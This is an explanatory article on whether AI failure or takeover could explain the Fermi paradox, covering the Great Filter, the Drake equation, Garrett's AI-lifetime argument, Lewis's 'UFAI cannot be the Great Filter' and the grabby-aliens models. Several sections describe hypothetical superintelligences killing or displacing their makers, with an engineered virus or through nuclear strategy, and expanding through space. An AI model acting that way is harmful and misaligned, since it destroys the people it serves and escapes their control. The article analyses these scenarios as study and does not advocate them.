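# Machine failure as an explanation for the Fermi paradox

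## The silence that needs explaining

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many apparent chances for alien civilisations to arise and the absence of any confirmed visitor, relic or signal from them. Our galaxy contains at least a hundred billion stars, many of them far older than the Sun, and a civilisation with a head start of a few tens of millions of years could have crossed it before humans existed. Some proposed explanations are that life almost never begins, or that civilisations are common but keep out of sight. Under the machine failure hypothesis, civilisations do arise, but they build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before they spread to other stars. The machines then break down, halt or destroy themselves, and neither they nor their makers spread any further. How much any of these explanations has to account for depends on how strongly we should have expected to find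 signs of other civilisations.

### From a lunchtime question to an argument

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. In the summer of 1950, he had lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico with his colleagues Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. They had talked about flying saucers on the walk over, and in the middle of the meal Fermi asked, unprompted, where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials.

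Fermi never published anything on the subject. In *Where Is Everybody?*, Jones printed the letters that the three guests sent him more than thirty years later, of which York's is the fullest. York recalled that Fermi estimated the chances of an Earth-like planet, of life on such a planet and of humans given life, then the likely duration of high technology. Fermi concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times. York also recalled him suggesting why they had not. Interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or technological civilisations might not last long enough to achieve it. York told Jones that his memory of these last remarks was hazy and that Jones should probably discount them. The idea that civilisations end too soon may therefore be as old as Fermi's question, but the only evidence for this is York's uncertain memory.

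Hart made the argument twenty-five years later, in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. If such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, he reasoned, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled it, as humans settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist.

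Hart sorted the other explanations of Fact A into four groups and rejected them all: space travel is infeasible (physical); extraterrestrials have chosen to stay away, or destroyed themselves before they could come (sociological); they have not had time to arrive (temporal); or they have come, though we do not observe them here now. His objection to the sociological group bears directly on machine failure. A reason for staying at home has to hold for every species at every stage of its history, because a single exception could settle the whole Galaxy. He allowed that one or two civilisations might have destroyed themselves in nuclear war, but found it implausible that every one of ten thousand had done so.

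In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's settlers with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. They are also called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann. According to Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, the attraction of machines is that they avoid both the cost of supporting humanoid travellers and the travellers' fragility. Tipler assumed a machine about as intelligent as a human. A superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would presumably find the job easier, so advanced AI seems to make the silence stranger. But Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, points out that Tipler's machines would have to operate for hundreds of millions of years and follow orders throughout, without deviation or evolution.

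Hart and Tipler both argued from the absence of visitors. In 1983 the scientist and novelist David Brin widened the puzzle to what he called the Great Silence. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (Ćirković 2016) defines it as a conflict between the existence of many other civilisations with the capacities we usually assume and our failure to detect any activities or traces of them anywhere in our past light cone (the region from which light has had time to reach us). On this definition, a visit is just one kind of evidence we might have noticed.

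Such evidence is called a technosignature, an observable trace of technology such as a radio signal, waste heat or an artefact. How conspicuous the traces are likely to be depends partly on how much energy a civilisation uses, which the Kardashev scale measures. A Type I civilisation commands the energy available on its planet, Type II the output of its star, and Type III the output of all the stars in its galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) puts humanity at about 0.7. A Type III civilisation could be visible from other galaxies, so the silence is a puzzle about other galaxies as well as our own.

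Gray objects to both the name and the logic. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, two years after Hart's paper, and in Gray's view it lends Fermi's authority to an argument that Hart and Tipler made. This had practical consequences, since Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he killed NASA's programme to search for signals in 1981. Gray holds that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never the existence of extraterrestrials. That reading relies heavily on the remarks York wanted Jones to discount, and Gray's quotation from York's letter starts just after the sentence reporting Fermi's conclusion that visits were overdue.

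Gray's objection to the logic is stronger, since nothing in the argument is self-contradictory. It rests on several premises, any of which could be false: that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that the settled state would then persist for millions or billions of years. Ćirković replies that physicists use the word "paradox" more loosely than logicians do. Olbers' paradox, the puzzle of why the night sky is dark, was a fruitful clash between expectation and observation. In that looser sense, the premises Gray doubts are places to look for an answer. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits another author, David Viewing, with first making the paradox explicit in 1975, and keeps Fermi's name because it has stuck.

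### How long it takes to cross the Galaxy

The premise about speed is easy to check. The Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so light needs 100,000 years to cross it. A ship at 1% of the speed of light needs a hundred times as long:

100,000 light years ÷ 0.01 light years per year = 10,000,000 years

The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so the crossing would take about 0.1% of its age.

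Settlers would have to stop on the way. Suppose they move in hops of 10 light years, each taking 1,000 years, and every new colony waits 10,000 years before it launches the next ship. Crossing the Galaxy takes 10,000 hops, so the waiting adds 100 million years to 10 million years of travel, and the total is still about 1% of the Galaxy's age. Hart assumed ships travelling at 10% of light speed and found that the frontier would pass through most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about double that if each pause lasted as long as a voyage. Tipler assumed the rockets of his day and got less than 300 million years. These estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, but the longest is only about 3% of the time available.

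Hart also calculated how much fuel a ship would need. A ship of mass M at 10% of light speed has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc², and fusing a mass F of hydrogen releases about 0.007 Fc². If a third of that energy moves the ship, reaching cruising speed takes 2.14 M of fuel, for a total starting mass of 3.14 M. The ship also needs fuel to brake, which multiplies the total by 3.14 again, to 9.88 M, or about nine tonnes of fuel per tonne of ship. Nobody can build such a ship today, but the energy required does not rule it out. At 1% of light speed, the kinetic energy per tonne is a hundred times smaller.

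The remaining possibility is that everyone else started too recently to have reached us. Hart argued that this would require a coincidence. The first species able and willing to travel between stars must have taken about 10 billion years to appear, and ours must then have followed within 2 million. The ages of planets make this seem even less likely. Crawford cites an average age of about 7 billion years for rocky planets in the Galaxy, compared with 4.5 billion for Earth. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, the average civilisation is 2.5 billion years ahead of us, which is long enough to cross the Galaxy 250 times at 1% of light speed.

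### The Drake equation

York's memory of Fermi's calculation closely resembles an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

Here N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals we could in principle detect today. The factors are:

- R, the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year;
- fp, the fraction of those stars that have planets;
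- ne, the average number of planets suitable for life around each star that has planets;
- fl, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears;
- fi, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves;
- fc, the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology we could detect;
- L, the average number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

The last four factors are unknown, and guesses at them differ enormously. Multiplying the first six factors gives the number of detectable civilisations that appear each year, and multiplying that by L gives the number that exist at any one time. In the same way, a town with 100 births a year and an average lifespan of 80 years has, in the long run, 8,000 inhabitants.

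Crawford considers an optimistic case in which one civilisation arises every year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would then exist at any time, or one for every hundred million stars. The nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, so we could easily have missed its signals. But over the life of the Galaxy, about 10 billion civilisations would have arisen, and any of them might have sent out something that outlasted it.

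The Drake equation has no factor for spreading, so this second number is easy to overlook. A short L explains why we have no neighbours to talk to, but it explains why nothing reached us from the billions of earlier civilisations only if they all ended before launching anything that could carry on without them. The machine failure hypothesis has to meet that stricter condition.

### The Great Filter

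The economist Robin Hanson gave the problem the form that most later writers use. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, lays out a path from dead matter to a civilisation that visibly fills space. It runs through the right kind of star system, a molecule that reproduces, simple single cells, complex single cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life and tool-using animals with big brains, then to where humanity is now, and finally to what he calls a colonisation explosion. He did not claim that the list was complete. The chance that a given star system gets all the way is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the ones before:

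P = p1 × p2 × p3 × … × pn

As far as anyone can see, none of the about a billion trillion (10²¹) stars in our past universe has reached the end, so P must be tiny. Hanson calls the step or steps that make P so small the Great Filter. No single step needs to be close to impossible. Hanson counted about nine hard biological steps and added two more, getting the right planet at the start and avoiding self-destruction at the end. If each of the eleven steps has on average a 1% chance of success, P is 10⁻²², and we should expect 0.1 successes among 10²¹ stars.

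We can't tell from the product alone which factors are small. They may come before the stage humanity has reached, for instance at the origin of life (an early filter), or after it (a late filter). Machine failure would be a late filter. The number that matters for us is the pass probability, the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to send out something lasting that spreads.

If one star in a million produces a civilisation like ours, then 10¹⁵ of them have existed. None has visibly spread, so the chance that such a civilisation does so can hardly be much more than one in 10¹⁵. If the early steps let through only one star in 10²¹, we are probably the only civilisation there has been, and the silence puts no limit on our prospects. The silence is therefore worse news for us if civilisations like ours arise easily. Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological steps,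 which he thought we understand least.

Hanson also argued that a late filter would have to act early in a civilisation's expansion. A few members of one species can start expanding even if the rest prefer to stay at home. Once settlements cover more space than any single disaster can reach, the survivors can resettle whatever they lose. A breakdown that explains the silence therefore has to strike before the expansion is well under way, or strike every settlement.

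### How an observation favours one explanation over another

Several explanations fit the silence, so choosing among them requires a rule for weighing evidence. Between any two explanations, an observation favours the one that makes it more probable. The strength of that support is the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two explanations, called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that your neighbours are away. At nine in the evening you see that their house is dark. When they are away, the house is dark on 90% of evenings, because they sometimes leave a lamp on. When they are at home, it is dark at that hour on 30% of evenings. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 in favour of "away". To update, multiply the odds you started with by this ratio:

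odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 to 4) × 3 = 3 to 4

Odds of 3 to 4 are a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Seeing the dark house more than doubles the probability that the neighbours are away, but they are still more likely to be at home because the starting odds of their being away were low.

An unsettled Galaxy is practically certain if life is so rare that we are alone, and also if machine failure stops every civilisation before it spreads. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is therefore about 1, so the absence of settlement doesn't favour either. Any preference has to come from how plausible each explanation was to begin with, or from another observation that is more probable under one than the other.

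## What the machine failure hypothesis claims

How plausible machine failure is to begin with depends on five premises:

1. Civilisations at our stage arise often.
2. Nearly all of them build advanced AI before they spread to other stars.
3. Nearly all such AI fails in a way that ends the civilisation or stalls it.
4. The failing machine leaves nothing behind that spreads or stays visible.
5. Nobody recovers from the failure and succeeds later.

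The machine failure hypothesis depends on premise 1. If civilisations like ours hardly ever arise, the Galaxy is empty whatever AI does, and what needs explaining is why they are so rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) gives the premise some support by disputing the view that intelligence had to wait for several very improbable evolutionary transitions. This removes one reason to think civilisations are rare but does not show that they are common.

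The other four premises each close a way out. A civilisation at our stage could spread without building advanced AI first (with probability a). It could build AI that keeps working, and spread with it (b). The AI could fail, but only after making something that spreads by itself (c). Or the AI could fail and the survivors could spread later (d). If we count each civilisation under the first of these that happens, the pass probability is

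p = a + b + c + d

and the chance that none of N independent civilisations spreads is (1 − p)^N. Take N = 10,000, the number Hart used when he doubted that nuclear war could have ended everyone. If one civilisation in 10,000 gets out, the chance of complete silence is about 37%. Now suppose that three of the routes stay closed but one civilisation in 1,000 escapes by the fourth. The chance of silence drops to about 1 in 22,000, whichever route it is.

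### What each premise has to rule out

Premise 2 is about the order of events, because self-replicating probes launched before the AI broke down would continue without it. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) similarly argues that a Great Filter is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox if it acts after such probes exist.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, puts the deadline at the stage when a civilisation can keep a self-extending industrial and computing system going beyond its home planet with little biological help. After that, he argues, spreading takes so few resources that someone will do it. A 10 kg probe at 1% of light speed has a kinetic energy of ½mv² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the sunlight that crosses a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply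 a probe for each of the 10,000 or so star systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe made two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion within a few million years. But supplying the kinetic energy is probably the easy part. Ten kilograms is very little for a machine that has to brake, mine and build, so the deadline may fall later than these figures suggest.

It is also unclear whether every civilization builds AI. A user of the online forum LessWrong, kithpendragon, raised this in a comment on Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), objecting that Raiden had made a very strong claim from a sample size of one. That one case, humanity, is also incomplete, since humans have not yet sent out anything that spreads through space.

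Premise 3 requires more than dangerous AI. The astronomer Michael Garrett suggests in *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, a summary of his own paper in The Conversation, that AI could be the Great Filter. But an AI that kills its makers and stays competent could spread in their place.

Premise 4 requires that whatever remains after the failure neither spreads beyond the planet nor is visible to us. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider what happens when an AI that rules a whole planet halts. Its robots might continue without supervision and evolve, and the possibilities they list include drones that start wars and machines that copy themselves without limit. If one lineage of such machines left the planet and kept copying itself, that would count as expansion even if the machines were mindless.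 The visibility requirement is looser, since a ruined planet that still gives off unusual gases or waste heat is compatible with the hypothesis as long as our telescopes would have missed it.

Premise 5 excludes recovery, which would be a problem for the hypothesis even if it were unlikely. If a fallen civilisation can rebuild and try again, with a 1% chance of success each time, a hundred attempts give it a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. Turchin argued in the comments on Raiden's post that many of the AI's makers would survive its halt with advanced technology of their own, and that a single such group would be enough to start an expansion.

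*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for our civilisation over a thousand years. The simulated society uses up a stock of resources, collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for a time (up to about a century in most scenarios), and then restarts with part of its original stock. Depending on the scenario, it is active for between 38% and 100% of the thousand years. A century of dormancy is very short compared with the ten million years that a slow crossing of the Galaxy takes. But the simulation's rules make every collapse end in a restart, and the delays are assumptions chosen to suit each scenario, not measurements. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about whether anyone would recover from losing a machine that ran everything.

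### Where the idea came from

A version of the hypothesis goes back at least to 2008, when a Russian-language blogger who wrote as "hitthelimit" published it on LiveJournal. In 2015, Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, described it to English-speaking readers as a claim that any sufficiently complex AI halts. As an AI improves itself, its power to solve problems grows so fast that it can carry out any set of goals in a finite time, and then it stops. Turchin admitted that he was simplifying and that hitthelimit would probably object to his summary. In a later paper, *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Turchin and Yampolskiy instead summarize the blogger's reasoning as the idea that anyone with an IQ of 1,000 would see that life is pointless and choose to stop existing.

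In both summaries the machine (or the mind) stops because it is so capable. If this were right, it would partly explain why every civilisation meets the same end, since great intelligence would lead there regardless of who built it. The weak point is the inference that a capable machine would stop. Turchin himself noted in 2015 that many goals have no natural end. In response to the version about pointlessness, Turchin and Yampolskiy argue that some beings able to replicate would find a way to live with the knowledge, perhaps by making themselves less intelligent.

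Turchin has never endorsed the machine failure hypothesis as a full answer to the Fermi paradox. In 2015 he did not agree that it completely explains the silence. A year later he told Raiden that halting does not explain the paradox, because an AI might launch probes before it crashed. He and Denkenberger rated late-stage halting a low-probability event.

Before Raiden's post of March 2016, people on LessWrong had often dismissed AI as a Great Filter because they expected its effects to be visible to us. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Raiden questioned the assumption that a badly built AI would be so competent, arguing that an AI can be faulty in many ways besides having the wrong goals. Most faulty AIs would simply crash or behave erratically without doing harm, while a few would improve themselves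 rapidly and become stable as they did so. Developers trying to get from the first kind to the second might pass through designs that can grow very powerful without ever becoming fully stable. Such an AI could destroy itself and the civilisation that made it.

Developers can fix a harmless crash and try again, so the outcome depends on the first AI powerful enough to prevent another attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of designs are harmless failures, 9% are powerful but unstable, and 1% are powerful and stable. The first powerful AI then has a 90% chance of being unstable. This makes premise 3 more plausible than a list of bugs would, but 90% is still far short of "nearly all", since about 1,000 of every 10,000 civilisations would have a stable AI.

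Raiden cites humans as evidence that an unstable mind could become powerful, since we gained power through general reasoning despite serious flaws. This is a fair reply to the view that a flawed mind must stay weak. But it is poor evidence that such a mind would destroy itself, because humans are the only flawed and powerful minds we know of, and we haven't died out.

Another commenter, Coacher, complained that the idea requires AI to kill its makers efficiently, not to spread, and to do both nearly every time. The five premises require slightly less, because the makers can survive as long as they permanently stay where they are. That would also have to happen nearly every time.

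### Three ways it could end

Machine failure means that the advanced AI on which a civilisation depends breaks down, halts or destroys itself, and nothing from that civilisation spreads through space afterwards. A breakdown does not count if engineers restart the AI within a week and the civilisation goes on to settle other star systems.

In the outcome Raiden had in mind, the AI destroys itself and its makers. Recovery is then almost impossible, unless another intelligent species later evolves on the same planet. But the conditions for this outcome are demanding, because the AI has to be capable enough to kill everyone and yet so disordered that no working copy of it survives.

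The AI may instead halt and take down whatever depended on it. Halting means the AI stops acting on the outside world, whether through a fault, a finished task or the loss of a reason to act. This could cause a collapse without any hostility and with hardly any violence by the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger note that when a ruling AI halts, every system it controls may stop too, including critical infrastructure, brain implants and defences against other AIs. Power, transport and food production once ran without computers, but the more an industry relies on them, the less it can do when they stop. Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilisation to a many-celled organism, in which a very small intervention can kill every cell. How many people die would depend mainly on how much self-sufficiency they had kept.

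The mildest outcome is a stall, in which the AI halts and its makers survive in some form but stop advancing and never expand. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) includes a future roughly like this, although AI is not what holds the civilisation back. The civilisation swings between growth and collapse, with a third collapse on the way, and its spaceflight is no better than that of the Apollo missions. Blanco and colleagues used the same future in their simulation, and their starting values imply that the civilisation is active for about 86% of the thousand years. A stalled civilisation may therefore be active, and even detectable from nearby, for most of its history. It is harder to explain why it would never expand. Its people once built an advanced AI, and they have millions of years to build a better one or to leave without it. Something has to stop them every time, and the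 original halt doesn't obviously do so.

### Cases at the edge

Suppose an AI is content to run one planet for ever and so succeeds completely by its own standard. Its makers might agree if they had asked for a safe and pleasant planet, or be appalled if they had asked for starships. Both cases would look the same to an astronomer elsewhere, because the civilisation would never arrive.

A better test of failure is whether the machine has stopped doing what the civilisation relied on it to do. None of these points of view gives a usable test. An AI that halts because it has finished its task has also succeeded by its own standard, yet such halting is central to hitthelimit's idea. If we went by the makers' wishes, we would judge identical machines differently when their makers wanted different things. If we took the astronomer's view, every reason for staying at home would count as a machine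 failure, and the hypothesis could hardly be wrong. The contented caretaker still does what its civilisation relied on it to do, so this is a stall without machine failure. It belongs with the explanations in which civilisations stay at home, and Hart's objection applies to it because every caretaker, everywhere, would have to remain content.

The same test applies to a possibility that Turchin and Denkenberger discuss, in which an AI moves into space and leaves its makers confined to their planet. The makers have stalled, but the AI is working and spreading, so this is a machine takeover, in which an AI displaces or kills its makers and competently pursues its own goals. We would still have to explain why we can't see the AI.

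*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) describes almost the reverse. Intelligent species learn to control reproduction, their populations shrink to nothing, and the machines that had taken over their work stop because they were only ever tools. Depopulation is therefore the root cause. Dougan also infers from the empty Galaxy that machines will never become conscious, since conscious machines would have colonised it. But a probe doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself, so his explanation requires that no machine ever keeps working without its makers, for whatever reason.

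A war fought with faulty automated weapons is harder to classify, because the classification depends on where the fault lies. Turchin and Denkenberger note that computer mistakes have been one of the main causes of nuclear near misses, and that quick human intervention, such as Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's in 1983, prevented war. If Petrov had acted differently, a simple computer error could have helped to end our civilisation without any advanced AI being involved. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine someone giving a robotic army the wrong command, which they class as human error, since the machines would have done what they were told. In a third case, an AI in charge of nuclear strategy chooses a disastrous plan to "win". This would be machine failure if the civilisation had entrusted its survival to that AI and nothing spread afterwards.

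A rough test for such cases is to imagine the same crisis with an AI that worked properly. If the war would still have happened, the explanation is war rather than machine failure. The distinction matters because Raiden preferred AI to nuclear war as a filter on the ground that any advancing civilisation would probably build AI, while not every civilisation would threaten itself with nuclear weapons. The hypothesis loses that advantage if ordinary wars count as machine failures simply because computers aimed the missiles.

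## Why a machine takeover alone does not explain the silence

A machine takeover, the best-known fear about advanced AI, does not by itself resolve the Fermi paradox. It would end a civilisation but leave behind a working machine, and we would still have to explain why we don't see that machine.

### Lewis's argument

Robin Hanson made this point in passing in a blog post. He was arguing that some disaster might still lie between us and the stars, and he added in brackets that it couldn't be an unfriendly superintelligence, because we ought to be able to see one. Gregory Lewis (2012), in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, turned the remark into an argument ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI, one whose goals conflict with human flourishing). It runs roughly as follows:

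1. An AI that kills its makers and pursues its own goals would itself last and expand through space.
2. If takeovers ended most civilisations at our stage, there would therefore be many expanding machines.
3. We would see those machines, or they would already have destroyed us.
4. We see none, and we are still here.
5. So takeovers cannot be the main part of the Great Filter.

The argument depends mostly on step 1. Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University gives the usual reason for believing it in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023), although he was arguing for the opposite conclusion. He treats advanced AI as a second intelligent species on its makers' planet and points to the Neanderthals, who died out after sharing a planet with our species. He relies on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with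 any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as survival, resources and better technology, because these help with almost any goal.

An AI that seeks resources might well push its makers aside, but it would also spread to other stars to get more. Bailey suggests that the filter may be the AI offspring of some earlier species, now moving through the cosmos and extinguishing any biological competitors that reveal themselves. Such machines would count as an expanding civilisation, so unless they also hide, their absence is as puzzling as any other civilisation's.

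Bailey's case for putting the filter in our future is also weak. He argues that if life were rare, Earth would be special, which would violate the Copernican principle that we should treat our planet as typical. But observers can only find themselves on a planet where life arose, however few such planets there are.

Ivliev expresses the case for spreading as an inequality. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything in one place, V the value of what would be lost, and c the cost of keeping backups elsewhere. Backups are worth having if

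pV > c

He had civilisations in mind, but the reasoning applies equally to a machine that has replaced one. Launching one 10 kg probe a year at 1% of the speed of light, for example, takes an average of 1.4 megawatts, about one part in seven billion of the power available to a civilisation that uses its whole planet's energy. Even if building the probes and replacing failures multiplied the power needed by a million, the programme would use only about 0.014% of what is available. The inequality assumes that the backups would work and that the machine aims to keep its projects going.

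Some machines might have goals that don't require expanding into space. One reader of Lewis's post imagined an AI with orders to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It puts everyone into artificial bliss, blows up the Sun and shuts down. Another reader replied that an AI trying to maximise its chance of success would send out probes to check that nothing had gone wrong. Either way, an AI that shuts down is an example of machine failure, because it has halted. If even a small share of takeover machines had open-ended goals, we would see those machines.

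Lewis also concluded that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead of us, the less you should think that takeover is the main danger, and vice versa. Suppose that each civilisation at our stage has a 10% chance of producing a takeover machine that we would see. If 100 such civilisations have existed within view, the chance of seeing no takeover machine is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If there has been only one, the chance is 90%. The silence is strong evidence against civilisations and takeovers both being common, but if civilisations are rare, it is only weak evidence about the chance of takeover.

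A machine takeover alone does not explain the silence, but that should not reassure us about superintelligence. As Lewis pointed out, intelligent life might arise on only one planet in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) and still have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence.

### Garrett's calculation

One commenter doubted that anyone had seriously defended the view that Lewis attacked. Twelve years later, Garrett (2024) came close to defending it in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, published in *Acta Astronautica*. Garrett assumes that technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that each develops AI, and then superintelligence, early in its history.

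Garrett describes two dangers. Before AI reaches superintelligence, rival groups build it into their weapons, and decisions made at machine speed escalate a conflict into something like global nuclear war, which destroys the AI along with its makers. A superintelligence no longer needs its makers. It may come to see their demands for energy and space as a nuisance and could get rid of them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with the machines would save anyone, because a biological component needs a lot of upkeep and offers the AI little in return.

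Settling several planets would reduce the risk. If AI destroyed one world, the others could learn from the disaster, and isolated outposts could test new systems safely. But Garrett expects AI to arrive before such settlements, because developing it is mostly a problem of computation, while space travel is limited by energy, materials and a harsh environment. Superintelligence might be a few decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement could take many decades or centuries. He expects every civilisation to face this mismatch and therefore to be detectable for only about 100 to 200 years. For humanity he recommends strict global regulation of AI and a faster move into space, though he doubts that regulators can keep up.

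He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. The three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 per year. For the other three, which cover life, intelligence and detectable technology, he adopts an optimistic combined value of 0.1:

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

With L between 100 and 200 years, N is 1 or 2. We would struggle to find one or two civilisations in the whole Galaxy, because large radio telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time and radio leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars. Garrett concludes that a short lifetime is consistent with the failure of searches so far.

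It is, but so are many other lifetimes. The 100 to 200 years come from his view of the race between AI and space travel and owe nothing to the search results. He mentions that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the last three factors. If those factors multiply to one in a million, the equation becomes

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.000001 × L = 0.0000001 L

and N is 1 even if civilisations last 10 million years. The searches cannot distinguish a galaxy where life is common and short-lived from one where it is rare and long-lived.

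If life is common, the radio silence also gives little reason to prefer a lifetime of 200 years to one of 100,000. On Garrett's optimistic factors, a lifetime of 100,000 years corresponds to 1,000 civilisations in the Galaxy, and Crawford's example showed that we could easily have missed even that many.

A more serious problem is that Garrett's argument requires the machines to perish too, and only the war scenario explains how they would. He writes that a post-biological civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He takes the fact that we see no civilisation using the energy of whole stars or galaxies as further support for a filter that stops everyone within a few centuries. In his conclusion, he does refer to the end of both biological and post-biological civilisations, but the engineered virus would kill only the biological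 one and leave the superintelligence running.

Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) also argues that a window of 100 to 200 years may fit biological civilisations, but that our searches should detect the activities of the machines that replaced them. Garrett's figures give one new civilisation every century, or about 100 million over the life of the Galaxy, and a single surviving machine from any of them could have settled the Galaxy.

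Garrett's proposed refuge, a settlement on another planet, has a related weakness. It protects settlers from a hostile AI only if the AI can't follow them, and a reader of Centauri Dreams objected that a superintelligence would get there first. If the AI can cross the Solar System, the settlement offers little protection, and the AI is already beginning to expand into space. If it can't, it is much less capable than the superintelligence Garrett describes.

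The gap between the arrival of dangerous AI and expansion into space is also shorter than Garrett suggests, because he compares AI with human settlement, while the relevant comparison for the Fermi paradox is with self-replicating probes. Ivliev guesses that humanity will have self-extending industry in space in 50 to 200 years, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* treats self-replicating machines as a near-term prospect. If the two technologies arrive within decades of each other, their order could easily vary between civilisations. Garrett does have a partial answer, since such a probe needs capable AI to run it, so a civilisation is unlikely to launch one long before it could build a dangerous AI.

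### Machines that arrive with their own light

A commenter on Lewis's original post gave a better reply, which disputes step 3. If takeover machines expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light that could have revealed them. Anyone observing the sky must live somewhere the machines have not yet reached, and almost all such observers see no sign of the machines.

The length of the warning is easy to work out. Light from an expansion that began D light years away reaches us after D years, and machines travelling at a fraction v of light speed arrive after D/v years. The gap is

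warning = D/v − D

Machines crossing the full 100,000 light years of the Galaxy at 99.9% of light speed would arrive 100 years after the light from their departure. At half the speed of light, they would arrive 100,000 years after it.

The physicist S. Jay Olson applied similar reasoning to the whole universe. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, asks how likely it is that at least one expanding civilisation is visible to us. Suppose that such civilisations appear at an unknown rate α. Machines at speed v can have reached us from only v³ of the volume from which light could have done so, because the radius of the region shrinks by a factor of v. If s is a constant that describes the history of the universe, then

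- the chance that nobody has reached us is e^(−αv³s);
- the chance that nobody is visible, given that nobody has reached us, is e^(−α(1−v³)s).

Since α could be almost anything, Olson first gives every order of magnitude the same weight, which makes the starting density proportional to 1/α. He then weights each value of α by how probable it makes the existence of observers exactly like us, a rule known as the self-indication assumption. He takes the number of civilisations at our stage to be proportional to α, so this second weight is α × e^(−αv³s). The α cancels the 1/α, and after normalising he is left with the density sv³e^(−αv³s). Averaging the chance of seeing nobody over this density gives

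∫ sv³ e^(−αv³s) × e^(−α(1−v³)s) dα = sv³ ∫ e^(−αs) dα = v³

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The chance that at least one expanding civilisation is visible is therefore 1 − v³.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Warning from 100,000 light years away | Chance that at least one expander is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 years | 87.5% |
| 0.8 | 25,000 years | 49% |
| 0.9 | 11,100 years | 27% |
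| 0.99 | 1,010 years | 3% |
| 0.999 | 100 years | 0.3% |

"Visible" here means only that the light has arrived, and a telescope might still have missed it. The result also depends on the self-indication assumption, and Olson notes that the main alternative makes detection somewhat less likely.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of "grabby" civilisations. These all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. If they expand at more than about 75% of the speed of light, we are more likely to see none than to see one, because any we could see would probably have arrived already and be here instead of us. In the model, grabby civilisations already control an estimated 40–50% of the universe, and we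 could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. If they are slower and their effects subtler, astronomers should find long circular arcs in the sky at the edges of their territories.

These models are consistent with an empty sky, but they assume that expanders are extremely rare. Hanson and colleagues estimate that each grabby civilisation will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so very few galaxies produce one. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) likewise finds that fast expansion is compatible with humanity's date of arrival only if expanders appear at a very low rate.

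Expansion at nearly the speed of light can't explain why our own Galaxy is silent if civilisations are common in it. If one appears every century, as Garrett's figures imply, and each produces machines that spread that fast, the first machines would have filled the Galaxy within about 100,000 years, and few civilisations could have arisen there afterwards. Nearly all of the few that saw an empty sky would have lived at the very beginning, but we appeared billions of years later. Another commenter on Lewis's post made this objection, and the defender of the light-speed reply admitted that our late arrival was worrying.

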